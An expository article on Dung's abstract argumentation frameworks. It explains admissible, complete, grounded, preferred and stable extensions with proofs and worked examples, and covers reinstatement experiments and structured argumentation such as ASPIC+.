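# Dung's abstract argumentation framework: how one graph of conflicting arguments can be evaluated in several consistent ways

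## Arguments as nodes, attacks as arrows, and the rules for evaluating them

An abstract argumentation framework models a dispute as a directed graph. Each node is an argument, and each arrow, called an attack, runs from one argument to another that it counts against. The framework contains no other information about the dispute. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, working at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, published the model in 1995, and it has since become a common starting point for research on formal argumentation in artificial intelligence.

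The model is meant to work out which arguments a reasonable person can accept together. There is often more than one answer, so two people can agree on every argument and every attack and still reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. This is harmless unless they must decide together, as on a court or committee. They then need a rule for combining defensible verdicts into one, and an obvious rule, such as a majority vote on each argument, can produce a verdict that nobody could defend.

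### Conclusions that new information can overturn

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and ordinary reasoning lacks it. *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, 1997) illustrates this with the principle that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. A court that follows the principle concludes innocence when there is no proof of guilt, and has to withdraw that conclusion if a proof arrives. If the principle is translated into classical logic as "whoever is not guilty is innocent", the defence has to prove that the accused is not guilty, and the formula yields no verdict when the evidence is inconclusive.

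In non-monotonic reasoning, new information can cancel old conclusions. By the early 1990s there were many formal systems for it, and much of their complexity came from conflicts between default rules. If one rule presumes innocence unless guilt is proved, and another presumes guilt unless innocence is proved, each can apply as long as the other has not.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed treating all of this as argument. He held that a statement is believable if someone can argue for it successfully against opposing arguments, a principle he traced to an old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. Deciding what to conclude then means working out which arguments survive.

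Much of Dung's case for the theory rests on showing that default logic and logic programming build arguments differently but can evaluate them by the same rules. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a rule applies when its prerequisite holds and its justification is consistent with everything else one believes. Dung turns a default theory into a graph whose arguments are pairs (K, k), where K is a set of justifications used as assumptions and k is a sentence that follows with their help. One pair attacks another when its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. In the courtroom example, any argument that concludes "guilty" attacks the pair ({not guilty}, innocent). Dung proves that the sets of beliefs permitted in Reiter's logic correspond exactly to the graph's stable extensions, one of the kinds of acceptable set he defines. He treats logic programs similarly.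 These are sets of if-then clauses in which "not b" means that b cannot be derived from the program. A program's stable models match the stable extensions of its graph, and its well-founded model, a more cautious reading of the program, matches the grounded extension. Wu, Caminada and Gabbay later proved the correspondence stated in the title of their 2009 paper, *Complete Extensions in Argumentation Coincide with 3-Valued Stable Models in Logic Programming*.

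An abstract framework covers only the evaluation of arguments. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin place this evaluation second in a three-step process: build arguments and attacks from a body of information, decide which arguments to accept, then read off the conclusions. The second step uses only the shape of the graph, so an argument's subject and plausibility make no difference once the arrows are in place, and an attack omitted in the first step stays missing. Baroni and colleagues credit this simplification with the formalism's wide reach, but they also warn against treating the formalism as a self-sufficient theory of argumentation.

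### Conflict, defence and admissible sets

An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (Ar, att), where Ar is a set of arguments and att ⊆ Ar × Ar is the attack relation. An argument x attacks an argument y when (x, y) belongs to att. For an argument x, let x⁻ be the set of its attackers. For a set S of arguments, let S⁺ be the set of all arguments that some member of S attacks.

Suppose Q attacks P, R attacks Q, and there are no other attacks. P does not attack Q, but R does, and so defends P. Since nothing attacks R, most people would accept P and R and reject Q. Dung's definitions extend this judgement to graphs of any size and shape.

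A set S is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member (S ∩ S⁺ = ∅). An argument that attacks itself therefore belongs to no conflict-free set. S *defends* an argument x if S attacks every attacker of x (x⁻ ⊆ S⁺). Dung called such an x "acceptable with respect to S", but later authors mostly use "defends". S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends each of its members. In the small example, {P, R} is admissible, and so is {R}, because R has no attackers. {P} is not admissible because it does not attack Q, which attacks P, and {Q} is not admissible because it does not attack R, which attacks Q.

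An argument can defend itself by attacking its attacker. The empty set, which represents accepting no arguments, is admissible in every graph because it has no members that could conflict or need defending. Every graph therefore has at least one admissible set.

### The function F, complete extensions and the grounded extension

An admissible set can leave out arguments that it defends. In the example, the set containing only R is admissible, but there is no reason to leave out P, since R attacks P's only attacker. A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Dung likens it to a confident reasoner who believes whatever he can defend.

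One function brings these definitions together. Let

F(S) = {x ∈ Ar : x⁻ ⊆ S⁺},

the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung calls it the characteristic function of the framework. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S), since this is only another way to write that S defends all its members. It is complete exactly when S = F(S): the inclusion S ⊆ F(S) expresses that S defends what it contains, and F(S) ⊆ S that it contains what it defends. Complete extensions are therefore the conflict-free *fixed points* of F, the conflict-free sets that F returns unchanged. One cannot drop the words "conflict-free" here. If A and B attack each other, the set {A, B} attacks both of them, hence defends both of them, and F returns it unchanged, although the two arguments exclude each other.

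Most of the theory rests on two properties of F. First, F is monotone, meaning that S ⊆ T implies F(S) ⊆ F(T). This holds because T attacks every argument that S attacks, and so defends every argument that S defends. Second, if S is conflict-free, then so is F(S). Suppose instead that F(S) contains an x and a y with x attacking y. Since S defends y, some z in S attacks x. Since S also defends x, some w in S attacks z. But w and z, which may be the same argument, are both in S, so S is not conflict-free, which contradicts the assumption.

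The *grounded extension* is the least fixed point of F. In a finite graph, it can be built by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. F(∅) contains the arguments that have no attackers, F(F(∅)) adds the arguments that these defend, and so on. Because F is monotonic, the sets only grow, so the process stops at a fixed point G. G is conflict-free because the empty set is and F preserves the property. It also lies inside every fixed point T, because ∅ ⊆ T gives F(∅) ⊆ F(T) = T, and repeating this step gives G ⊆ T. Each graph therefore has exactly one grounded extension, which is also its smallest complete extension.

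For P, Q and R the calculation takes two steps: F(∅) = {R}, F({R}) = {P, R}, and F({P, R}) = {P, R} again. If every argument in a graph has an attacker, F(∅) is empty, so the grounded extension is the empty set. For infinite graphs, Dung shows that the union of the finite stages is the grounded extension if each argument has only finitely many attackers. For the general case, *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which guarantees a least fixed point for every monotone function from sets of arguments to sets of arguments.

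### The Fundamental Lemma, preferred and stable extensions

The grounded extension suits a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what he cannot avoid accepting. A bolder one wants to accept as much as possible, and for that it matters whether an admissible set can grow without breaking. Dung's *Fundamental Lemma* settles the point:

If S is admissible and defends both x and y, then S ∪ {x} is admissible and still defends y.

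To prove this, note that S is admissible, so S ⊆ F(S), and that S defends x, so x ∈ F(S). Hence S ∪ {x} ⊆ F(S). F(S) is conflict-free because S is, so its subset S ∪ {x} is too. S ∪ {x} also attacks everything that S attacks, so it defends everything that S defends, including x, y and the members of S. Dung instead supposes an attack between x and a member of S and derives a contradiction. He omits the case in which x attacks itself, which the proof through F(S) also covers.

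A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Dung infers from the lemma that every framework has one. If we start with any admissible set, such as the empty set, and keep adding arguments that it defends, one at a time, the lemma guarantees that the set stays admissible. In a finite graph, this process ends at a complete extension, but that extension may not be preferred. For example, if A and B attack each other, the empty set defends neither, so the process adds nothing, even though {A} is admissible. We therefore have to allow moves to any larger admissible set. Each move adds at least one argument, so in a finite graph the moves must end, and the final set is a preferred extension.

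In an infinite graph, the arguments may never run out, so the proof also needs Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory. Take a family of admissible sets, each containing the ones before it, and form their union. If one argument in the union attacked another, some set in the family would already contain both, which is impossible because an admissible set contains no attacks. Each argument in the union is also still defended, because the union includes the set that defended it. The union is therefore admissible, and Zorn's lemma then gives an admissible set that is not contained in any larger one.

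Since the climb can start from any admissible set, every admissible set is contained in some preferred extension. To show that an argument belongs to a preferred extension, it is therefore enough to find one admissible set that contains it. Every preferred extension is also complete, because if it defended an argument it did not contain, the lemma would let us add that argument.

A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, that is, S ∩ S⁺ = ∅ and S ∪ S⁺ = Ar. Every stable extension is also a preferred extension. It is admissible because any argument that attacks a member must lie outside the set, so the set attacks it back. It is maximal because adding any outside argument would create a conflict. Some graphs have no stable extension, and the simplest of these is a single argument that attacks itself. Bondarenko and colleagues find the stable approach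 "unnecessarily opinionated" because it requires taking a stand on every issue, even those irrelevant to the conclusion at hand.

A *semantics* is a rule that determines which sets of arguments are permitted in a given graph, and each permitted set is one possible evaluation of the graph. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) still treats Dung's four semantics (complete, grounded, preferred and stable) as the classical ones.

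### The same verdicts as labels

An extension shows which arguments a person accepts. It does not show separately which of the others the person rejects and on which he has no opinion. A *labelling* makes the difference visible by giving every argument exactly one of the labels "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) and "undecided". A *complete labelling* obeys two rules:

- an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out;
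- an argument is out if and only if at least one of its attackers is in.

The remaining arguments are undecided. The two rules imply that an undecided argument has no attacker that is in and at least one that is undecided. An argument without attackers must be in, since "all its attackers are out" holds trivially. Caminada and Gabbay (2009, *A Logical Account of Formal Argumentation*) compare the rules to a gunfight in which a person survives if and only if all their attackers are dead. They suggest that anyone who understands this has basically understood abstract argumentation and can set aside fixed points and admissibility.

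Complete extensions and complete labellings correspond one to one, which Caminada and Gabbay prove as follows. Given a complete extension S, we label its members in, the arguments in S⁺ out, and the rest undecided. No argument receives two labels, because S is conflict-free. The second rule holds by the definition of S⁺. The first holds because S = F(S), so x belongs to S exactly when x⁻ ⊆ S⁺, meaning that all attackers of x are out. Conversely, given a complete labelling, let S be the set of arguments that are in. By the second rule, S⁺ is the set of arguments that are out. The first rule then becomes "x ∈ S if and only if x⁻ ⊆ S⁺", so S = F(S), and S is conflict-free because all attackers of its members are out.

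The special extensions can then be recognised by their labels. One complete labelling accepts more arguments than another exactly when it also rejects more. The grounded labelling has the fewest arguments in, the fewest out and the most undecided. Preferred labellings have as many as possible in and as many as possible out, and stable labellings have none undecided. Caminada and Gabbay checked all the combinations and found that Dung's original four semantics cover all but one, complete labellings with as few undecided arguments as possible, which give semi-stable semantics. All these comparisons are by set inclusion, not by number, so a preferred extension with one member can exist alongside another with two, provided that neither contains the other.

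### Five arguments worked through

A graph that Caminada has used in several papers shows all of these notions at once. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, give it as their first example, and it returns in the chapter by Baroni and colleagues. It has five arguments and six attacks: A and B attack each other, B attacks C, C attacks D, D attacks E, and E attacks C. In one line,

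A ⇄ B → C → D → E → C.

A and B attack each other on the left, three arguments including C form a cycle of attacks on the right, and a single arrow from B to C connects the two groups.

A set of five arguments has 32 subsets, most of which contain an attack and can be ruled out immediately. A and B conflict, as do any two of C, D and E, so a conflict-free set can include at most one argument from each group. The attack between B and C rules out that pair too. This leaves eleven sets. The table shows what each one attacks, what it defends, and how it is evaluated.

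| Set S | S⁺ (attacks) | F(S) (defends) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | complete and grounded |
| {A} | {B} | {A} | complete and preferred |
| {B} | {A, C} | {B, D} | admissible, not complete |
| {C} | {D} | {E} | no answer to B or E |
| {D} | {E} | ∅ | no answer to C |
| {E} | {C} | {D} | no answer to D |
| {A, C} | {B, D} | {A, E} | no answer to E |
| {A, D} | {B, E} | {A, C} | no answer to C |
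| {A, E} | {B, C} | {A, D} | no answer to D |
| {B, D} | {A, C, E} | {B, D} | complete, preferred and stable |
| {B, E} | {A, C} | {B, D} | no answer to D |

Four of the eleven are admissible: ∅, {A}, {B} and {B, D}. {A} and {B} are admissible because A and B each attack their only attacker. {D} is not, because C attacks D and D attacks only E. Adding B makes the set admissible, since B attacks C. The other sets all contain a member of the circle with an attacker that nothing in the set attacks.

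The complete extensions are the admissible sets whose entries in the first and third columns match. The empty set defends nothing, because every argument in this graph has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the empty set is a fixed point. {A} attacks only B, and A is the only argument whose attackers all lie in {B}, so {A} is also a fixed point. {B} is admissible but not complete, because it defends D by attacking C but does not contain D. Anyone who accepts B has no reason left to withhold judgement on D. Adding D gives {B, D}, which attacks A, C and E and defends only B and D. The three complete extensions are therefore ∅, {A} and {B, D}.

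The smallest of them, the empty set, is the grounded extension. The preferred extensions are {A} and {B, D}. {A} cannot be enlarged, because B conflicts with A and the table shows that adding C, D or E leaves an attack unanswered. Only {B, D} is stable, because it attacks all three arguments outside it. {A} attacks B but none of the arguments in the cycle of C, D and E.

The table also shows why accepting A does not settle that circle. The set {A, C} defends {A, E}, which defends {A, D}, which in turn defends {A, C}, so no argument in the circle defends itself. Accepting B settles the circle only because B attacks C from outside it, and once C is out, D is in and E is out.

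| Complete extension | A | B | C | D | E | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | grounded |
| {A} | in | out | undecided | undecided | undecided | preferred |
| {B, D} | out | in | out | in | out | preferred and stable |

A reader can check each row against the two labelling rules. In the row for {A}, for instance, C has one attacker that is out (B) and one that is undecided (E). C cannot be in because not all its attackers are out, and it cannot be out because none of them is in.

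Admissible sets also have labellings, but the rules are weaker. An argument that is in must have all its attackers out, and one that is out must have an attacker that is in, but any argument may be left undecided. Sets and labellings therefore no longer match one to one. As Caminada and Gabbay point out, {B} has two admissible labellings, since C may be out or undecided. When B and D are in, E may also be out or undecided, so the four admissible sets have six admissible labellings in total.

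This laxer notion can be read naturally as a discussion. Caminada and Pigozzi imagine a proponent who accepts D. An opponent points out that he must then reject C, and asks on what grounds. He replies that he accepts B. This obliges him to reject A, and if asked why, he can point to B again. He has now given a reason for everything he has accepted or rejected, and nobody has mentioned E. His position, with B and D in, A and C out and E undecided, is an admissible labelling. A complete labelling also requires reasons for abstentions. His is not complete, because D is in and attacks E, so he has no good reason to abstain on E.

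### How the semantics fit together

Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, every complete extension is admissible, and every admissible set is conflict-free. None of the converses holds in general. In the five-argument graph, {A} is preferred but not stable, ∅ is complete but not preferred, {B} is admissible but not complete, and {C} is conflict-free but not admissible. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so it is a subset of every preferred and every stable extension, though it need not be preferred or stable itself. A graph has exactly one grounded extension, at least one complete extension, and at least one preferred extension, and it may have any number of stable extensions, including none.

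When a semantics permits several extensions, there are two common ways to judge a single argument. An argument is *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one permitted extension, and *sceptically accepted* if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, A, B and D in the five-argument graph are credulously accepted, and no argument is sceptically accepted. Under stable semantics, the only extension is {B, D}, so B and D are sceptically accepted and A is not accepted in either sense. Two people who agree on the whole graph can therefore disagree about A, either because they use different semantics or because they hold different extensions under the same one.

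Dung notes that the arguments sceptically accepted under preferred semantics do not always form the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues give a graph in which two arguments attack each other, both attack a third, and the third attacks a fourth. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, each made up of one of the first two arguments and the fourth, so the fourth is sceptically accepted. Yet the fourth argument alone is not an admissible set, because it does not counter the third. Each preferred extension contains a different argument that defends the fourth, so their intersection contains no defender.

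All these evaluations are consistent in the sense that the accepted arguments do not attack one another and together attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. This differs from logical consistency, which requires that a set of sentences could all be true together. {A} and {B, D} are both consistent in the first sense, although they contradict each other over A and B, and nothing in the graph shows which is right. The conclusions of accepted arguments may also be logically inconsistent if whoever built the graph did not draw an arrow for every conflict. Baroni and colleagues treat the consistency of conclusions as a separate research problem.

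Requiring arguments to be defended can give odd results. Dung mentions a graph in which A attacks itself and B, and there are no other attacks. The only admissible set is empty, because B does not attack back and A cannot belong to a conflict-free set. One could reasonably argue that B should be accepted because A defeats itself. Dung left this problem for later work.

A person can accept an argument without believing it. A retrospective published 25 years later under the same title as Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives the example of someone who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it.

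## A quarrel over negotiations: a graph with one evaluation

Dung opens his 1995 paper with a mock quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. They disagree about whose government is to blame for the lack of negotiations. I says that his government cannot negotiate with A's because A's does not even recognise it. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. I answers that A's government is a terrorist government.

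Both accusations rely on an unstated rule that whoever brings about a state of affairs is responsible for it unless he had a justification. I applies the rule to the refusal by A's government, and A applies it to the refusal by I's. In his last remark, I gives a justification for his own government's refusal, so A can no longer use the rule to blame that government. Dung says that if the quarrel stops there, I has had the last word and has successfully argued that A's government is responsible.

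Dung calls I's two arguments i1 and i2, and A's argument a. He draws three attacks: i1 and a attack each other, and i2 attacks a. In one line,

i1 ⇄ a ← i2.

Nothing attacks i2, because A has not yet answered the charge of terrorism.

### Computing the grounded extension

The calculation starts from the empty set and applies the function F, which returns everything that a set defends.

- The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. The only one is i2, so F(∅) = {i2}.
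- The set {i2} attacks a, which is the only attacker of i1, so it defends i1. It also defends i2, which needs no defence. It does not defend a, because it attacks neither of a's attackers. So F({i2}) = {i1, i2}.
- The set {i1, i2} still attacks only a, so it defends the same two arguments, and F({i1, i2}) = {i1, i2}.

The grounded extension is therefore {i1, i2}, and a is out. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) describes the same procedure without the function. We accept every argument that has no attackers, delete whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeat. Here we accept i2 and delete a, which leaves i1 without an attacker. A graph with n arguments needs at most n steps, since each step adds at least one argument until the process stops.

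Infinite graphs can take longer. They arise in practice because some systems generate infinitely many arguments from a finite list of rules. Suppose an argument x has infinitely many attackers, and the procedure deletes the first at step one, the second at step two, and so on. After any finite number of steps, x still has attackers, so it can enter only after infinitely many steps. Dung left open how long such a process could run. Andrews and San Mauro prove that for graphs with countably many arguments, its length can be any countable ordinal, where ordinals are numbers that extend counting past the finite.

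In the quarrel, the grounded extension is also the only complete extension. The admissible sets are ∅, {i1}, {i2} and {i1, i2}, but the first three are not complete because each defends an argument it leaves out. {i1, i2} is preferred, and it is also stable because it attacks a, the only argument outside it. Since all these extensions are the same set, a cautious reasoner and a bold one accept the same arguments.

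### How a new argument changes the verdict

They would not have agreed one remark earlier. The table shows the quarrel as it grows. The last two rows, which are not in Dung's paper, show two replies A might make to i2.

| Arguments so far | Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | none | {i1} | {i1} |
| i1, a | i1 ⇄ a | ∅ | {i1} and {a} |
| i1, a, i2 | i1 ⇄ a ← i2 | {i1, i2} | {i1, i2} |
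| i1, a, i2, and d: "That charge is false" | i1 ⇄ a ← i2 ← d | {d} | {d, i1} and {d, a} |
| i1, a, i2, and t: "So is yours" | t → i1 ⇄ a ← i2 | {i2, t} | {i2, t} |

After A's first reply, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and either accusation is defensible. Adding i2 settles the dispute in I's favour. If A then refutes the charge of terrorism, he only restores the deadlock, because i1 still attacks a. If he instead makes the same charge against I's government, his own government also has a justification for refusing recognition, so both accusations fail and neither government is to blame.

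Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, point out that building arguments is monotonic, in that new knowledge can add arguments but cannot remove any. The evaluation is non-monotonic. This is compatible with the monotonicity of F, which concerns growing sets of arguments within one fixed graph, whereas a new argument changes the graph and therefore F.

The acceptance of i2 also depends entirely on what A has said so far. Nobody has shown that A's government is a terrorist government, but Dung's definitions accept the claim because the graph contains no objection to it.

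### The uniqueness theorem

Dung proves that a graph has a single evaluation if it is *well-founded*, meaning that it has no infinite sequence of arguments x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each argument after the first attacks the one before it. A path from any argument to one of its attackers, then to an attacker of that attacker, and so on, must therefore end at an argument with no attackers. The graph's single evaluation is its only complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable.

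To prove this, let G be the grounded extension of a well-founded graph, and suppose G is not stable. Then some argument x lies outside G and G does not attack it. G does not defend x, because G contains everything it defends, so x has an attacker y that G does not attack. This y also lies outside G, because G does not attack x. The same reasoning therefore applies to y, and repeating it gives an endless sequence in which each argument is attacked by the next. A well-founded graph has no such sequence, so G must be stable. Every complete extension contains G and cannot contain anything more, because G attacks everything outside itself, so every complete extension equals G.

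In a finite graph, an infinite sequence of attackers has to revisit some argument, so the condition means that there are no cycles of attacks, counting a self-attack as a cycle. In an infinite graph, ruling out cycles is not enough. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) contains an infinite graph, part of which is an endless line of arguments in which each attacks the next. Tracing attackers back along the line always leads to its beginning, so the theorem applies, but it would not if the attacks in the line were reversed. In a simplified version, where 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and so on, the only complete extension is the set of odd numbers. If the attacks are reversed, there is still no cycle, but every argument has an attacker and there are three complete extensions: the odd numbers, the even numbers and the empty set.

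The quarrel, by contrast, has a cycle but only one evaluation. Because i1 and a attack each other, the sequence i1, a, i1, a, … never ends, so the theorem does not apply. Dung's condition is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. The last step of the proof still applies, because it does not use the condition. It shows that whenever the grounded extension is stable, it is the only complete extension. Here i2 attacks a from outside the cycle, so a is out, no argument remains undecided, and the grounded extension is stable.

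According to *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, a graph has exactly one preferred extension if and only if one admissible set contains all the others. In the quarrel, {i1, i2} is that set. Without i2, {i1} and {a} are both admissible, and no admissible set contains both. Having exactly one preferred extension is a weaker property than having exactly one complete extension. If A and B attack each other and B also attacks itself, {A} is the only preferred extension, but the empty set is also complete, so a cautious reasoner may still abstain.

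### Reinstatement in theory and in experiments

The argument i1 is no longer secure once argument a attacks it, but becomes secure again when i2 defeats a. This is *reinstatement*: an argument becomes acceptable again because something defeats its attacker. In the quarrel, i1 also defends itself by attacking a. The usual textbook graph, C → B → A, has no such counterattack. It has the same structure as the earlier chain of P, Q and R. Only C defends A, and all of Dung's semantics accept A and C and reject B.

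Henry Prakken, in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* (2002), reports that the philosopher John Horty rejects the principle in its direct form, where all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions. An invented example shows why someone might reject it. Tweety is a bird, so it flies; Tweety is a penguin, so it does not fly; Tweety is a penguin sitting in an aeroplane, so it flies. The third argument defeats the second, so we can again conclude that Tweety flies, but being a bird is still not a good reason to conclude it. This objection does not apply to the quarrel, because i2 concerns whether a refusal was justified, not which government is to blame.

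Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people reason this way. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them 18 short problems, built from six sets of arguments. One set was about a car:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
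- B: The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed today.

Participants saw A alone, then A with B, then all three. Each time they rated A's conclusion on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 once B attacked it, and 5.2 once C had attacked B. Confidence recovered 1.2 of the 1.9 points it had lost. The fall, the partial recovery and the remaining gap of 0.7 points were all statistically significant.

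The fall to 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, is roughly what one would expect if people rejected A, because losing the reason to think the car will halt is not a reason to think it will keep going. The incomplete recovery is harder to reconcile with Dung's theory, in which a reinstated argument is as acceptable as one that was never attacked. Rahwan and colleagues had thought it equally possible in advance that confidence would end up above its starting level, since people would have seen an objection fail. They suggest that it ended up lower because hearing one objection prompts people to think of others.

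Their control data suggest another explanation. They asked 18 other people how far C weakened B, and confidence in B's conclusion fell only from 5.1 to 4.1. So people who had heard C still thought the battery was about as likely as not to be working, which would contradict A's premise, and some lasting doubt about A is reasonable. An attacker that people half believe can still weaken the argument it attacks, whereas in Dung's theory an attacker that is out has no effect.

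In a further experiment with 47 people and new material, confidence in A again fell and only partly recovered. For about half of the participants, C was replaced by two arguments that attacked each other as well as B. This is the four-argument graph described earlier, on which only preferred semantics sceptically accepts A. Confidence in A recovered as well as it did with a single defender, whether or not participants thought one of the two rivals was better. Rahwan and colleagues count this in favour of preferred semantics, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

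Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, raise a more basic problem, which is that Rahwan and colleagues never checked whether participants saw the attacks as one-way. If B includes the claim that the battery is working and A rests on the assumption that it is not, each contradicts the other, and earlier research had found that people more often read such conflicts as mutual. On that reading the graph is A ⇄ B ⇄ C, and A's status is open both before and after C appears. Grounded semantics then predicts no recovery for A, whereas it predicts full recovery if the attacks are one-way, and the observed result lies between the two.

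Guillaume and colleagues therefore used arguments in which one source discredits another, for example a later study that corrects the mistakes of an earlier one. They recruited 130 students in Luxembourg, 45 of whom worked on simple reinstatement in groups of three. The students drew the attacks themselves and got 83 per cent of the possible arrows right before discussion and 89 per cent after it. They then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, and most often accepted A and C and rejected B. For A, their answers differed significantly from an even spread over the three options only after discussion. The instructions favoured the theory's answers, because the researchers told the students to accept arguments by default and to reject any argument that another gave them reason to reject. The results therefore show that people can follow the rule when someone explains its first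 step, but not that they follow it unprompted.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Polberg and Hunter conclude that reinstatement occurs in short, simple dialogues like those from Dubai. They add that this does not show it occurs in complex dialogues, where people's own views are more likely to interfere. They take the intermediate ratings as a reason to model degrees of belief.

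A related experiment bears on what people count as an adequate defence, which by Dung's definition must answer every objection. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, showed 301 people a claim with several objections and asked them to explain the claim by choosing from a list of further arguments. When there were three objections, only 214 of the 1,212 explanations (18 per cent) answered all of them without including anything irrelevant, though random choice would have produced fewer. Over half consisted of a single argument, which could not have answered all three. But Scheffers and colleagues had told participants to assume that the claim was true, so a partial answer may have seemed enough for an explanation even to people who would demand more before accepting the claim.

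### What the nodes hide

How well the graph represents the quarrel depends on the decisions behind its arrows. According to Dung, A argues that I's government is *also* responsible. Two governments can share the blame, so the conclusions of i1 and a contradict each other only if we assume that just one side can be at fault. The mutual attack depends on that assumption, but a reader who sees only three nodes and three arrows cannot identify or question it.

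Leaving out an attack can do more damage. Caminada and Amgoud show this with a man called John. He wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so presumably he is married. He often goes out until late with his friends, so presumably he is a bachelor. These two inferences are *defeasible*, meaning that they usually hold but allow exceptions. There are also two *strict* rules, which have no exceptions: if John is married he has a wife, and if he is a bachelor he does not. This yields six arguments:

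- A1: John wears the ring.
- A2: John goes out late.
- A3: from A1, John is married.
- A4: from A2, John is a bachelor.
- A5: from A3, John has a wife.
- A6: from A4, John does not have a wife.

In several previously proposed systems, arguments attack each other only when one contradicts a statement in the other. A5 and A6 contradict each other, so they attack each other. Neither "married" nor "bachelor" is the negation of the other, so nothing attacks A3 or A4. The grounded extension is {A1, A2, A3, A4}, and the system's output is that John is a married bachelor. Preferred semantics gives the same result, because both preferred extensions contain A3 and A4 and differ only in whether they add A5 or A6.

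The fault is in the graph, which lacks a conflict that exists in the material. Looking for incompatible pairs does not always repair it. In another of Caminada and Amgoud's examples, b and e are plausible, c is certain, and a strict rule says that b and e together exclude c. Any two of the three statements are compatible, so no argument attacks another, and the system accepts all three. An earlier system by Prakken and Sartor handles the John example correctly but fails on this one. A system by García and Simari handles both but fails on a slightly longer example.

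Caminada and Amgoud respond with conditions that any such system should meet. Its conclusions should not contradict each other, even after one applies all the strict rules to them. They should also include everything that follows from them by strict rules. A system that accepts "John is married" without "John has a wife" violates this last condition. Caminada explains in his later handbook chapter, *Rationality Postulates*, that the conditions apply to conclusions because those are what people want from the system, and arguments are the means of reaching them.

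To meet the conditions, Caminada and Amgoud change how the graph is built but keep Dung's evaluation. They first add the reversed form of each strict rule. If being married implies having a wife, then not having a wife implies not being married. A5 now extends to an argument A7 that John is not a bachelor, which attacks A4, and A6 extends to an argument A8 that he is not married, which attacks A3. Under grounded semantics this is enough, and the system accepts only that John wears the ring and goes out late. Under preferred semantics John can still be a married bachelor, because A3 attacks A8 in return and A4 attacks A7, which defends them both. Caminada and Amgoud therefore also forbid attacks on a conclusion reached by a strict rule, so an attack has to target an earlier defeasible step. A3 and A4 can then no longer attack A8 and A7, which leaves two sensible positions. Either John is married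 and not a bachelor, or he is a bachelor and not married.

*Structured argumentation* develops this reply into a general method. Its best-known framework is ASPIC+, by Modgil and Prakken, which grew out of the system that Caminada and Amgoud repaired. In ASPIC+, as summarised in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), one builds arguments from premises using strict and defeasible rules, and three definitions determine which arguments attack which. An argument *undermines* another by contradicting one of its ordinary premises, *rebuts* it by contradicting a conclusion it reached by a defeasible rule, and *undercuts* it by showing that a defeasible rule it uses does not apply. Preferences between arguments can cancel some of these attacks, and Dung's semantics then evaluates the arguments using the attacks that remain.

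In these terms, i2 undercuts a, because I does not deny that his government refuses recognition, only that blame follows from the refusal. Once the rules are written down, a program can find the attacks. Deveci and colleagues, who use ASPIC+ to test language models, compared two separately written programs on 11,400 evaluations, and the two agreed on the grounded status of every claim. But this agreement only shows that the attacks follow from the rules. Someone still has to write the rules, and if a strict rule is missing, the result can again be that someone is both married and a bachelor.

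ASPIC+ still applies Dung's semantics to a plain graph, which does not show which arguments are parts of others. In *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, Liao (2026) proposes to keep that information in a framework (A, D, Sub), consisting of a set of arguments, the direct attacks between them, and a relation that records which arguments are immediate parts of which. To defend an argument, a set must counter every attack on the argument or any of its parts, by attacking either the attacker or a part of it. An admissible set that contains an argument must also contain all its parts. The function that maps a set to the arguments it defends is still monotone, so there is still a grounded extension, and the complete extensions are still the function's conflict-free fixed points.

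Liao proves that such a framework can be translated into an ordinary graph with the same extensions by turning each attack on a part into an attack on every argument that contains it. The translation does not record where the conflict arose. If someone refutes a premise shared by three arguments, the ordinary graph shows three attacks of equal standing, and a reader cannot tell that they all come from one objection. This matters for explaining a verdict and for updating it when the premise changes. Liao's definitions do not supply missing conflicts. If John's six arguments are entered with only the attacks between A5 and A6, A3 and A4 also count as accepted under these definitions, because accepting an argument commits a person to its parts but not to what follows from it.

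## The Nixon diamond: two arguments that attack each other

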